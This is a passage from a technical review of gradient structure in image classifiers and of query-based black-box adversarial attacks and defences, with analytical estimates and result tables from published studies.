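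Earlier measurements of how slowly gradients change along random directions came from two robust networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, slight noise reduces the cosine to 0.64. The flat-boundary model is therefore less reliable for ordinary networks, even when the noise is far too weak to change most labels.

### Gradients that point away from natural images

Natural images occupy a tiny part of pixel space. We can picture them as lying close to a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) proposed that gradients point mostly away from this surface, and called the effect "gradient leaking".

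Training data constrain a classifier only on the surface. Adding a function that is zero on the surface leaves every prediction for natural images unchanged but can greatly change the gradient perpendicular to the surface. Li and colleagues also argue that networks tend to use small-scale features, such as textures, when these are easy to learn from. Images vary only slightly along such features, so a classifier that uses them needs a steep gradient in those directions.

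They approximated the surface by the leading principal components of the images, the perpendicular directions along which images vary most. They then measured the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the space spanned by those components, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. The table compares their results with the shares for isotropic gradients in 150,528 dimensions.

| Components (share of image variation) | Isotropic gradients | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
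|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 400 (90%) | 0.27% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 14.5% |
| First 1,241 (95%) | 0.82% | 10.2% | 9.6% | 28.4% |
| First 6,351 (99%) | 4.2% | 44.9% | 62.8% | 58.8% |

The gradients of ordinary networks lie outside the main directions of image variation more than the images themselves do. The 400 components that contain 90% of the variation in images contain only 2% of a ResNet-50 gradient. If the surface the images lie on and the decision boundary are both flat, a 2% share means that the boundary is about seven times closer for someone who can move in any direction than for someone who can move only along the surface.

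But these gradients favour the directions in which images vary. The 400 components contain about seven times as much of the gradient as they would of an isotropic gradient, and the 6,351 components more than ten times as much. Noise drawn from the space of the 6,351 components has a typical alignment 3.3 times the isotropic value for ResNet-50 and 3.9 times for VGG-16. By the same argument as for CaffeNet's singular vectors, the effective dimension of the gradients is at most about 31,000 for ResNet-50 and 16,000 for VGG-16.

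This is consistent with the spatial correlations, because the leading principal components of natural images are mostly smooth patterns. The covariance between two pixels depends mainly on the displacement between them, so the components resemble Fourier waves. The lowest-frequency waves have the most variance.

Li and colleagues also tracked the share during training on CIFAR-10, using a DenseNet and a Wide ResNet. Leaking was severe before training, fell to its lowest level after the first pass through the data, then increased again. They suggest that networks first learn large-scale features and later add small-scale ones that improve accuracy but reduce robustness. Gradients measured early in training could therefore have much more image-like structure than those of the finished network.

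They repeated the CIFAR-10 measurement on the smallest adversarial perturbations instead of the gradients and got almost identical shares. This makes it more reasonable to use the boundary normals from the universal-perturbation studies as a substitute for loss gradients, at least for this property.

### Gradients of robust networks

The gradients of adversarially trained networks look like faint drawings of the image, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured this on 10,000 ImageNet images with Swin transformers. For each image, it computed the correlation across pixels between the log of the gradient's size and the log of the edge strength, which is how sharply the image changes at that pixel. The average correlation was −0.44 for ordinary training and +0.57 for adversarial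 training.

The size of each derivative is partly predictable from the image in both networks. Derivatives tend to be larger at edges in the robust network and in flat regions in the ordinary one, so an attacker who concentrates noise on edges would do better than chance against the robust network and worse than chance against the ordinary one. The prediction is rough, since edge strength accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the logarithm of the gradient's size in the ordinary network and a third in the robust one. Edge strength also doesn't predict the sign of each derivative, which the attacker needs as well.

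The gradient's direction, as well as its size, seems to contribute to robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network with a penalty that made the gradients of its class scores line up with image edges, without directly penalising their size. The network classified 35% of images correctly under a strong attack, compared with 56% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training.

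Adversarial training also makes gradients sparser, possibly because of how it limits the perturbation. If the attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε, the loss rises by up to about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, called the L1 norm. Training against such an attacker therefore penalises this norm. Among gradients of length one, the L1 norm is 1 if only one derivative is nonzero, about 0.8√d if the derivatives are Gaussian, and √d if they all have the same size. For a given length, the penalty is therefore smaller for gradients with a few large values. If the limit were on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the penalty would depend only on the gradient's length, not its direction.

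*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this argument for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the numbers of images and hidden units grow while ε and the penalty on the weights shrink at matched rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, this one minimises the average L1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity. The theorem covers a training objective closely related to adversarial training and is exact only in the limit of very weak attacks. In the paper's experiments, adversarial training reduced the average L1 norm and made the gradients sparser.

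Some of the sparsity remains unexplained. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared adversarial training with a method that penalises the L1 norm directly on unperturbed images. The adversarially trained network had many more derivatives very close to zero, and almost all of the difference came from the green channel. They suggest that the special role of green in camera sensors might be responsible, but could not test this.

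The image-like gradients of robust networks make smooth random noise more effective than isotropic noise. Li and colleagues found that the smallest adversarial perturbation was on average 6.4 times longer for the adversarially trained ResNet-152 than for an ordinary one. If the decision boundaries are flat, isotropic noise would also have to be about 6.4 times longer to change the prediction. But within the first 400 principal components, the typical alignment between gradients and random noise is 2.6 times as high for the robust network, so noise from this space would have to be only about 2.4 times longer.

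## Random search that uses the model's answers

Smooth noise improves the odds of a blind guess by only a modest factor. An attacker who can query the model gains much more by combining its answers to many poor guesses into a good one.

### Adding up the answers

Suppose the attacker can read the loss. They take a tiny step along each of q random, mutually perpendicular directions to measure the loss's slope, then multiply each direction by its slope and add the results.

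The sum is the projection of the gradient onto the space that the q directions span. Its squared cosine with the gradient is the sum of the q squared alignments. Each of these averages 1/d, so the cosine is about

√(q/d).

The best of q blind draws has an alignment of only about √(2 ln q / d). Keeping only that draw discards the other q − 1 answers, whereas the sum uses all of them, including negative slopes, which show that the attacker should move the opposite way. The sum's squared cosine therefore grows in proportion to q instead of ln q.

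An attacker who sees only labels can still learn the sign of each slope. They first find a point on the decision boundary by binary search between two images with different labels. From there, whether a tiny step changes the label shows whether the slope in that direction is positive or negative. Multiplying each direction by its sign and adding the results gives an estimate whose cosine with the gradient is about √(2q/(πd)), or 80% of the value for exact slopes. In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) proved a formula of this kind and put the cosine at around 0.02 for 100 queries on a 224×224 colour image. The more precise value is 0.0206, compared with 0.026 for exact slopes.

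The table compares the methods for d = 150,528. The last column gives the perturbation length needed to reach a flat boundary after 10,000 queries, as a multiple of the distance to that boundary.

| | Cosine, 100 queries | Cosine, 10,000 queries | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of q blind draws | 0.0078 | 0.011 | 90 |
| Sum using signs only | 0.021 | 0.21 | 4.9 |
| Sum using exact slopes | 0.026 | 0.26 | 3.9 |

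With 100 queries, adding up exact slopes is about three times as good as keeping the best draw. With 10,000 queries it is 23 times as good, although the attacker has explored less than 7% of the dimensions.

Most attacks split their queries over many small steps and re-estimate the gradient at each one. If the loss is linear, this makes no difference. The estimates from T steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their sum is √T times as long as one of them but reaches T times as far along the gradient. The sum's cosine with the gradient is therefore still √(q/d), where q is the total number of queries. Splitting the queries helps only because it lets the attacker follow the gradient as it changes.

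None of these results depends on how gradients vary across images, because the attacker's directions are isotropic.

### Accept or reject

Random search needs no estimate of the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts from a perturbation of random vertical stripes and repeatedly proposes a change to one randomly placed square of pixels. In each colour channel, the change moves every value in the square to its upper or lower limit. The attack keeps the change only if the model's answer shows a smaller gap between the correct class's score and the highest rival score. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

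If the loss is linear and the proposals are isotropic with fixed length, the search accepts half of them. The accepted steps are nearly perpendicular to each other, and each has an average alignment of √(2/(πd)) with the direction that helps the attacker. After q queries, the cosine between the total perturbation and that direction is about √(q/(πd)), which is 0.015 for 100 queries and 0.14 for 10,000. This is 71% of the cosine that signs alone can give, because the search discards a bad direction instead of reversing it.

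Andriushchenko and colleagues also proved a convergence result for losses that aren't linear. It requires the proposals δ to average zero, to have a limited mean squared length, and to satisfy

average of |δ·v| ≥ c × (step size) × (length of v)

for every vector v and some positive constant c. In other words, no direction may be invisible to the proposals. If the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance, the proof shows that the expected improvement from one query is at least

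½ × average of |δ·G| − (K/2) × average of |δ|²,

where G is the gradient with its full length. The first term is the gain from sometimes moving the right way, and the second allows for curvature.

The first term depends on the input dimension d. For isotropic proposals of length s, the average of |δ·G| is about 0.8·s|G|/√d. The best step length is then 0.4|G|/(K√d), and the guaranteed improvement is about 0.08|G|²/(Kd). The improvement shrinks by one factor of √d because the proposals align poorly with the gradient, and by another because the steps must be shorter to keep curvature from cancelling the small gain. A step along the gradient guarantees an improvement of |G|²/(2K), about 950,000 times as much at d = 150,528.

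Real attacks succeed after far fewer queries than this comparison suggests. K has to account for the most strongly curved direction, but a random step usually moves little along that direction. The attacker also only needs to cross a boundary, not reach the point where the gradient vanishes.

For squares in which every value gets its own random sign, the paper's lower bound on the average of |δ·v| shrinks as 1/d instead of 1/√d. The 1/d rate comes from the worst case, where the gradient is concentrated on one pixel that the square rarely covers. If all the derivatives have the same size, these squares align with the gradient as well as isotropic proposals do.

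The actual attack gives all values in a square the same sign within each colour channel, and then the condition fails. If the gradient is a checkerboard, its values cancel in any square with an even side, so these proposals have zero slope. (The paper's formula for this counterexample is (−1)^(kl), for row k and column l, which doesn't cancel. The exponent should be k + l.) Sharing signs loses the guarantee but works better on gradients whose neighbouring values agree. In the extreme case, where the gradient is constant across a square 50 pixels wide, a shared sign gives about 60 times the slope that independent signs would.

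### What isotropic gradients would imply

If gradient directions were isotropic across images, no fixed way of sampling could beat isotropic sampling on average. When an attacker queries q perpendicular directions, the squared cosine between the resulting estimate and the gradient is the squared length of the gradient direction's projection onto the span of those directions. For isotropic gradients, this averages q/d whichever directions the attacker chose. Directions that aren't perpendicular span at most q dimensions, so they can't do better. Choosing each direction after seeing the earlier answers doesn't help either, because those answers give no information about the rest of the gradient.

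The argument assumes that the loss is nearly linear, that perturbations have equal Euclidean length, and that gradient directions are unrelated to the boundary distance. So if structured sampling improves an attack, the improvement is evidence against isotropy only if the attacks being compared differ in nothing but the sampling.

Comparing an attack's performance in random subspaces of different sizes cannot distinguish isotropic gradients from gradients that lie in few dimensions. Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Subspace Attack*, made this comparison on a CIFAR-10 network. With 2,000 of the 3,072 dimensions, the attack failed on about 10% of images, roughly as often as in the whole space, and its performance barely changed once the subspace had more than 500 dimensions. They took this as a sign that the problem has fewer dimensions than it appears to, but isotropic gradients would give the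 same flat curve. A random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains about m/d of any gradient's squared length, and q queries within it recover q/m of that share, which is about q/d of the total for every m.

Subspaces chosen for their smoothness are more informative. In QEBA, the cosine is about 0.8ρ√(q/n), where n is the dimension of the subspace and ρ is the length of the gradient direction's projection onto it. For isotropic gradients, ρ is about √(n/d) for every fixed subspace, and n cancels. Li and colleagues report that ρ can reach 0.5 with a sixteenth of the dimensions, where isotropy predicts 0.25. This doubles the cosine, which is worth four times as many queries. (They put the new cosine for 100 queries at around 0.06, but the formula gives 0.041, and their own upper bound is 0.052.)

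Li and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on 50 pairs of ImageNet images, using only its predicted labels. Sampling from the whole space brought the mean squared change per pixel value below 0.001 for 16% of the pairs within 5,000 queries. Sampling from two smooth subspaces did so for 40% to 42%, and sampling from a third subspace, built from the leading principal components of other networks' gradients, did so for 36%. Principal components should capture more of the gradient than any other subspace of the same size, but Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 examples were too few to estimate them well.

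Cheng and colleagues made one of the cleanest comparisons, because they limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation and varied only the search directions. One version drew isotropic directions. Another drew random values on a 50×50 grid for each colour and enlarged the grid to image size, which produces blocks of constant colour. They allowed up to 10,000 queries per image on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries in successful attacks. Its last two rows use a surrogate, which the next subsection explains.

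| Directions | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
| Blocks | 99.1%, 910 | 100.0%, 372 | 99.7%, 429 |
| Isotropic with surrogate | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| Blocks with surrogate | 99.1%, 649 | 99.8%, 250 | 99.6%, 232 |

Blocks reduced the number of queries by 30% to 50% without lowering the success rate on any network. The blocks are the same for every image, so they would not have reduced the number of queries if the gradients were isotropic and the loss were linear.

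### What Square Attack's variants isolate

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested their design on a ResNet-50 by changing one choice at a time, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 0.05. Every variant eventually succeeded on all the images, so their average query counts are directly comparable.

| Pixels changed in each proposal | Independent signs | One sign per colour channel |
|---|---|---|
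| Scattered at random | 401 | 339 |
| In a square | 153 | 73 |

The bottom row isolates the effect of the correlation between neighbouring values. Both variants change the same kind of square by the same amount and differ only in the signs. A shared sign halves the number of queries, as expected if neighbouring derivatives tend to have the same sign. A shared sign helps much less for scattered pixels, which are mostly far apart.

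The gradient's covariance can't explain the fall from 401 queries to 153 in the left column. With independent signs, the mean squared alignment of a proposal with any gradient is 1/d for scattered pixels and nearly the same for squares, which differ only because of effects at the image's edges. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that a square covers whole convolutional filters, so it can change a first-layer unit more. But in a linear model, the gradient would already include this advantage. The gain must come from effects that the linear model leaves out, or from how the alignments vary around their average as the search replaces parts of its earlier perturbation.

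The initial stripes are also a structured guess. Against a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, the attack needed a median of one query, so for at least half of the images a random pattern of stripes changed the label before the search had used any feedback. This is literally a successful random-direction attack, but the stripes vary in only 672 of the 150,528 dimensions, so their distribution is far from isotropic.

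### The random-field comparison

Sahu and colleagues compared sampling methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, with at most 1,000 queries per image and the same limit of 0.05 per pixel value. Their baseline, natural evolution strategies (NES), estimates the gradient from Gaussian directions and takes many small steps. A second version uses low-frequency Fourier waves instead. The third attack estimates the gradient with the Gaussian random field described earlier. The table gives success rates and the average number of queries in successful attacks.

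| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, Gaussian directions | 72.5%, 453 | 55.7%, 464 | 45.0%, 448 |
| NES, low-frequency waves | 84.4%, 395 | 70.5%, 406 | 53.6%, 418 |
| Random field | 95.2%, 57 | 92.0%, 84 | 75.0%, 170 |

Only the comparison between the two NES versions comes close to isolating the effect of the gradient's covariance, because they use the same algorithm with different search directions. Using waves as the directions raises the success rate by 9 to 15 percentage points. This supports the conclusion that gradients tend towards smooth patterns, but it doesn't test the fitted random field.

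The random-field attack's much larger advantage reflects several differences at once. The attack takes a single step of the full permitted size, while NES needs queries for every small step until its perturbation is large enough. This alone could explain much of the fall from 395 queries to 57. Sahu and colleagues also tuned their attack's settings by grid search for each network but used settings from earlier work for NES. Fitting the model adds an average of only 0.2 queries per image.

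An attack doesn't need a covariance model to have a high success rate. In the same comparison, a combinatorial search called Parsimonious, which has no such model, succeeded against VGG-16 on 99.1% of images, with an average of 165 queries.

The random field affects the estimate in a simple way when the attacker queries along its eigenvectors, which are Fourier waves. The estimate is the sum of the queried waves, each multiplied by its measured slope and by a weight

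1 / (1 + λσ²/h²),

where 1/λ is the model's variance along the wave, σ is the assumed error in each measured change in loss, and h is the distance moved in each query. If σ is small, every weight is close to 1 and the covariance has no effect. With the published settings for MNIST, λσ²/h² is at least 78, so each weight is nearly proportional to the variance and smooth waves count for more.

For VGG-16, the model's variance is nearly the same across the few dozen smoothest waves, which are the ones a typical attack queries. For these waves, the covariance matters mainly because it lets a slope in one colour channel influence the estimate for the others.

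Sahu and colleagues tested the weights on MNIST by replacing the covariance with the identity matrix, which makes all the weights equal. They compared both versions with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the true gradient. The random-field version overtook that method after about 75 queries, while the identity version did worse than it at every budget between 20 and 200 queries. If both versions queried the same waves, this comparison isolates the effect of the covariance better than the ImageNet results do.

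But the random field doesn't seem to succeed by estimating the gradient better. The cosine between its perturbations and those of the fast gradient sign method was around 0.3 with 40 queries and around 0.2 with 200. Exact slopes along 200 perpendicular random directions in 784 dimensions would give a cosine of 0.51 with the gradient, or about 0.34 between their sign patterns. An attack that beats the true gradient with a worse estimate of it must gain from how the classifier behaves farther from the image. At limits of up to 0.3 per pixel value, smooth perturbations may suit the shape of the boundary better. Attack success is therefore weaker evidence about the covariance of gradients than direct measurements of autocorrelation.

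### Directions borrowed from another model

An attacker can also sample directions around a surrogate model's gradient at the image under attack. This can work even if gradient directions are isotropic across images, because the sampling distribution changes with each image.

Cheng and colleagues worked out how strongly to rely on the surrogate. Let C be the average of each sampling direction times its transpose, so that its trace is 1. If the attacker adds up q independent directions multiplied by their slopes, the best rescaling of the sum recovers a share

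(gᵀCg)² / [(1 − 1/q)·gᵀC²g + gᵀCg/q]

of the gradient's squared length, where g is the gradient direction. For isotropic sampling this is q/(d + q − 1), almost the same as for perpendicular directions.

Now let v be the surrogate's gradient direction and α its alignment with g. Cheng and colleagues give every sampling direction a share λ of its squared length along v and spread the rest evenly over the other dimensions. The best choice of λ depends on α², q and d:

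- If α² is at most 1/(d + 2q − 2), the best λ is zero.
- If α² is at least (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2), the best λ is 1, and the attacker follows the surrogate without estimating anything.
- In between, λ rises with α² and usually falls as q grows.

With 50 queries in 150,528 dimensions, these limits correspond to alignments of 0.0026 and 0.026. A surrogate whose gradient is 88.5 degrees from the true one is therefore better than anything this method could learn from 50 queries. At an alignment of 0.01, the best λ is about 1.1%. A larger λ would waste queries measuring the same direction repeatedly.

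The attacker must first use a few queries to estimate α. With a ResNet-152 as the surrogate, this method reduced the average number of queries against ResNet-50 from 673 to 265, at the same success rate of 99.6%. With λ fixed at 0.05, the average was 511. The surrogate was most useful at the start of an attack, and its alignment with the true gradient fell as the perturbation grew.

Yan and colleagues used the gradients of several reference models as search directions. For a CIFAR-10 network, these gradients captured much more of the target's gradient than the same number of random directions. Their attack needed 392 queries on average and failed on 0.3% of images, compared with 713 queries and 1.2% for a method that exploits smoothness and the similarity of gradients between successive steps. The reference models worked even when trained on a small dataset that shared no images with the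 target's training data.

Cheng and colleagues' λ is optimal only for random directions that all lean towards v. The attacker can do better by measuring the slope along v once and spending the other queries on directions perpendicular to it. The squared cosine is then

α² + (1 − α²)(q − 1)/(d − 1),

so the surrogate's contribution simply adds to that of the queries.

In 2025, *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* extended this idea to attackers who see only labels. They look for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. They can find the distance along any direction by binary search, which takes several queries, or use a single query to learn whether tilting the direction slightly would shorten the distance. The paper's Prior-OPT method uses one query per random direction and adds the results into one estimate. It then uses binary search to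 measure the slopes along this estimate and along each surrogate's gradient, so that better surrogates get more weight. If the attacker used only signs, even a perfect surrogate would get no more weight than a random direction, and the cosine would fall to 1/√q.

The surrogates' squared alignments again add to the random directions' contribution. At 150,528 dimensions, a surrogate gradient with an alignment of 0.1 contributes as much as about 2,400 random directions when the model returns only labels.

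The results depend strongly on whether the surrogate resembles the target. The table gives the average length of the perturbation after 10,000 queries on ImageNet.

| Surrogates | Target: ResNet-101 | Target: Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 9.9 |
| One (ResNet-50) | 2.2 | 9.6 |
| Two | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Five | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate helped greatly against another ResNet but hardly at all against the Swin transformer. Adding ConViT, itself a transformer, as a second surrogate halved the length for Swin. Against another vision transformer, using only a ResNet-50 gave a slightly worse result than using no surrogate (5.2 compared with 4.6). Universal perturbations also transfer poorly from other architectures to transformers.

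### Answers that mislead the search

A defender can interfere with the search by altering the model's answers. In 2026, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* proposed returning slightly altered probabilities. The most likely label stays the same, but the gradient of the loss that the attacker calculates from these probabilities points away from the true gradient.

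For an accept-or-reject search with Gaussian proposals and very small steps, the chance of a wrong decision is θ/π, where θ is the angle in radians between the true and the exposed gradient. A decision is wrong when the proposal has a positive component along one gradient and a negative component along the other. This depends only on the proposal's direction within the plane of the two gradients. Because the Gaussian is rotationally symmetric, all directions in that plane are equally likely, and the two components have opposite signs for a share θ/π of them. At 50 degrees, 28% of decisions are wrong. At 90 degrees, half are wrong, so the model's answers are useless to the search.

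Wrong decisions slow a search less than this suggests, because most of them involve proposals that would barely change the loss. On a linear loss, a search that follows the exposed gradient makes cos θ times the usual progress along the true gradient. Reaching the same alignment therefore takes 1/cos²θ times as many queries, or 2.4 times as many at 50 degrees.

This effect is too small to explain the defence's results. For a CIFAR-10 network, the average angle during Square Attack stayed between 25 and 28 degrees, which should increase the number of queries by only about a quarter. The undefended attack needed 112 queries on average, far below the limit of 1,000, yet the defence reduced its success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%. More likely, the search reaches a low point of the false loss and then rejects every proposal, including ones that would really help. The theorem doesn't cover this, because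 it describes a single decision. It also subtracts a correction that grows with the step size and the dimension, so it guarantees little for steps as large as Square Attack's.

Averaging repeated answers doesn't remove the bias, because the defence gives the same answer every time. But the defence doesn't change the predicted label, so it doesn't protect against attacks that use only labels.

Structured proposals also change which angle determines the chance of a wrong decision. If the proposals have covariance C, it is the angle between the true and exposed gradients after multiplying each by the square root of C. When the two gradients differ mainly in fine detail, an attacker who proposes only smooth changes will make few wrong decisions, even if the angle in pixel space is large.
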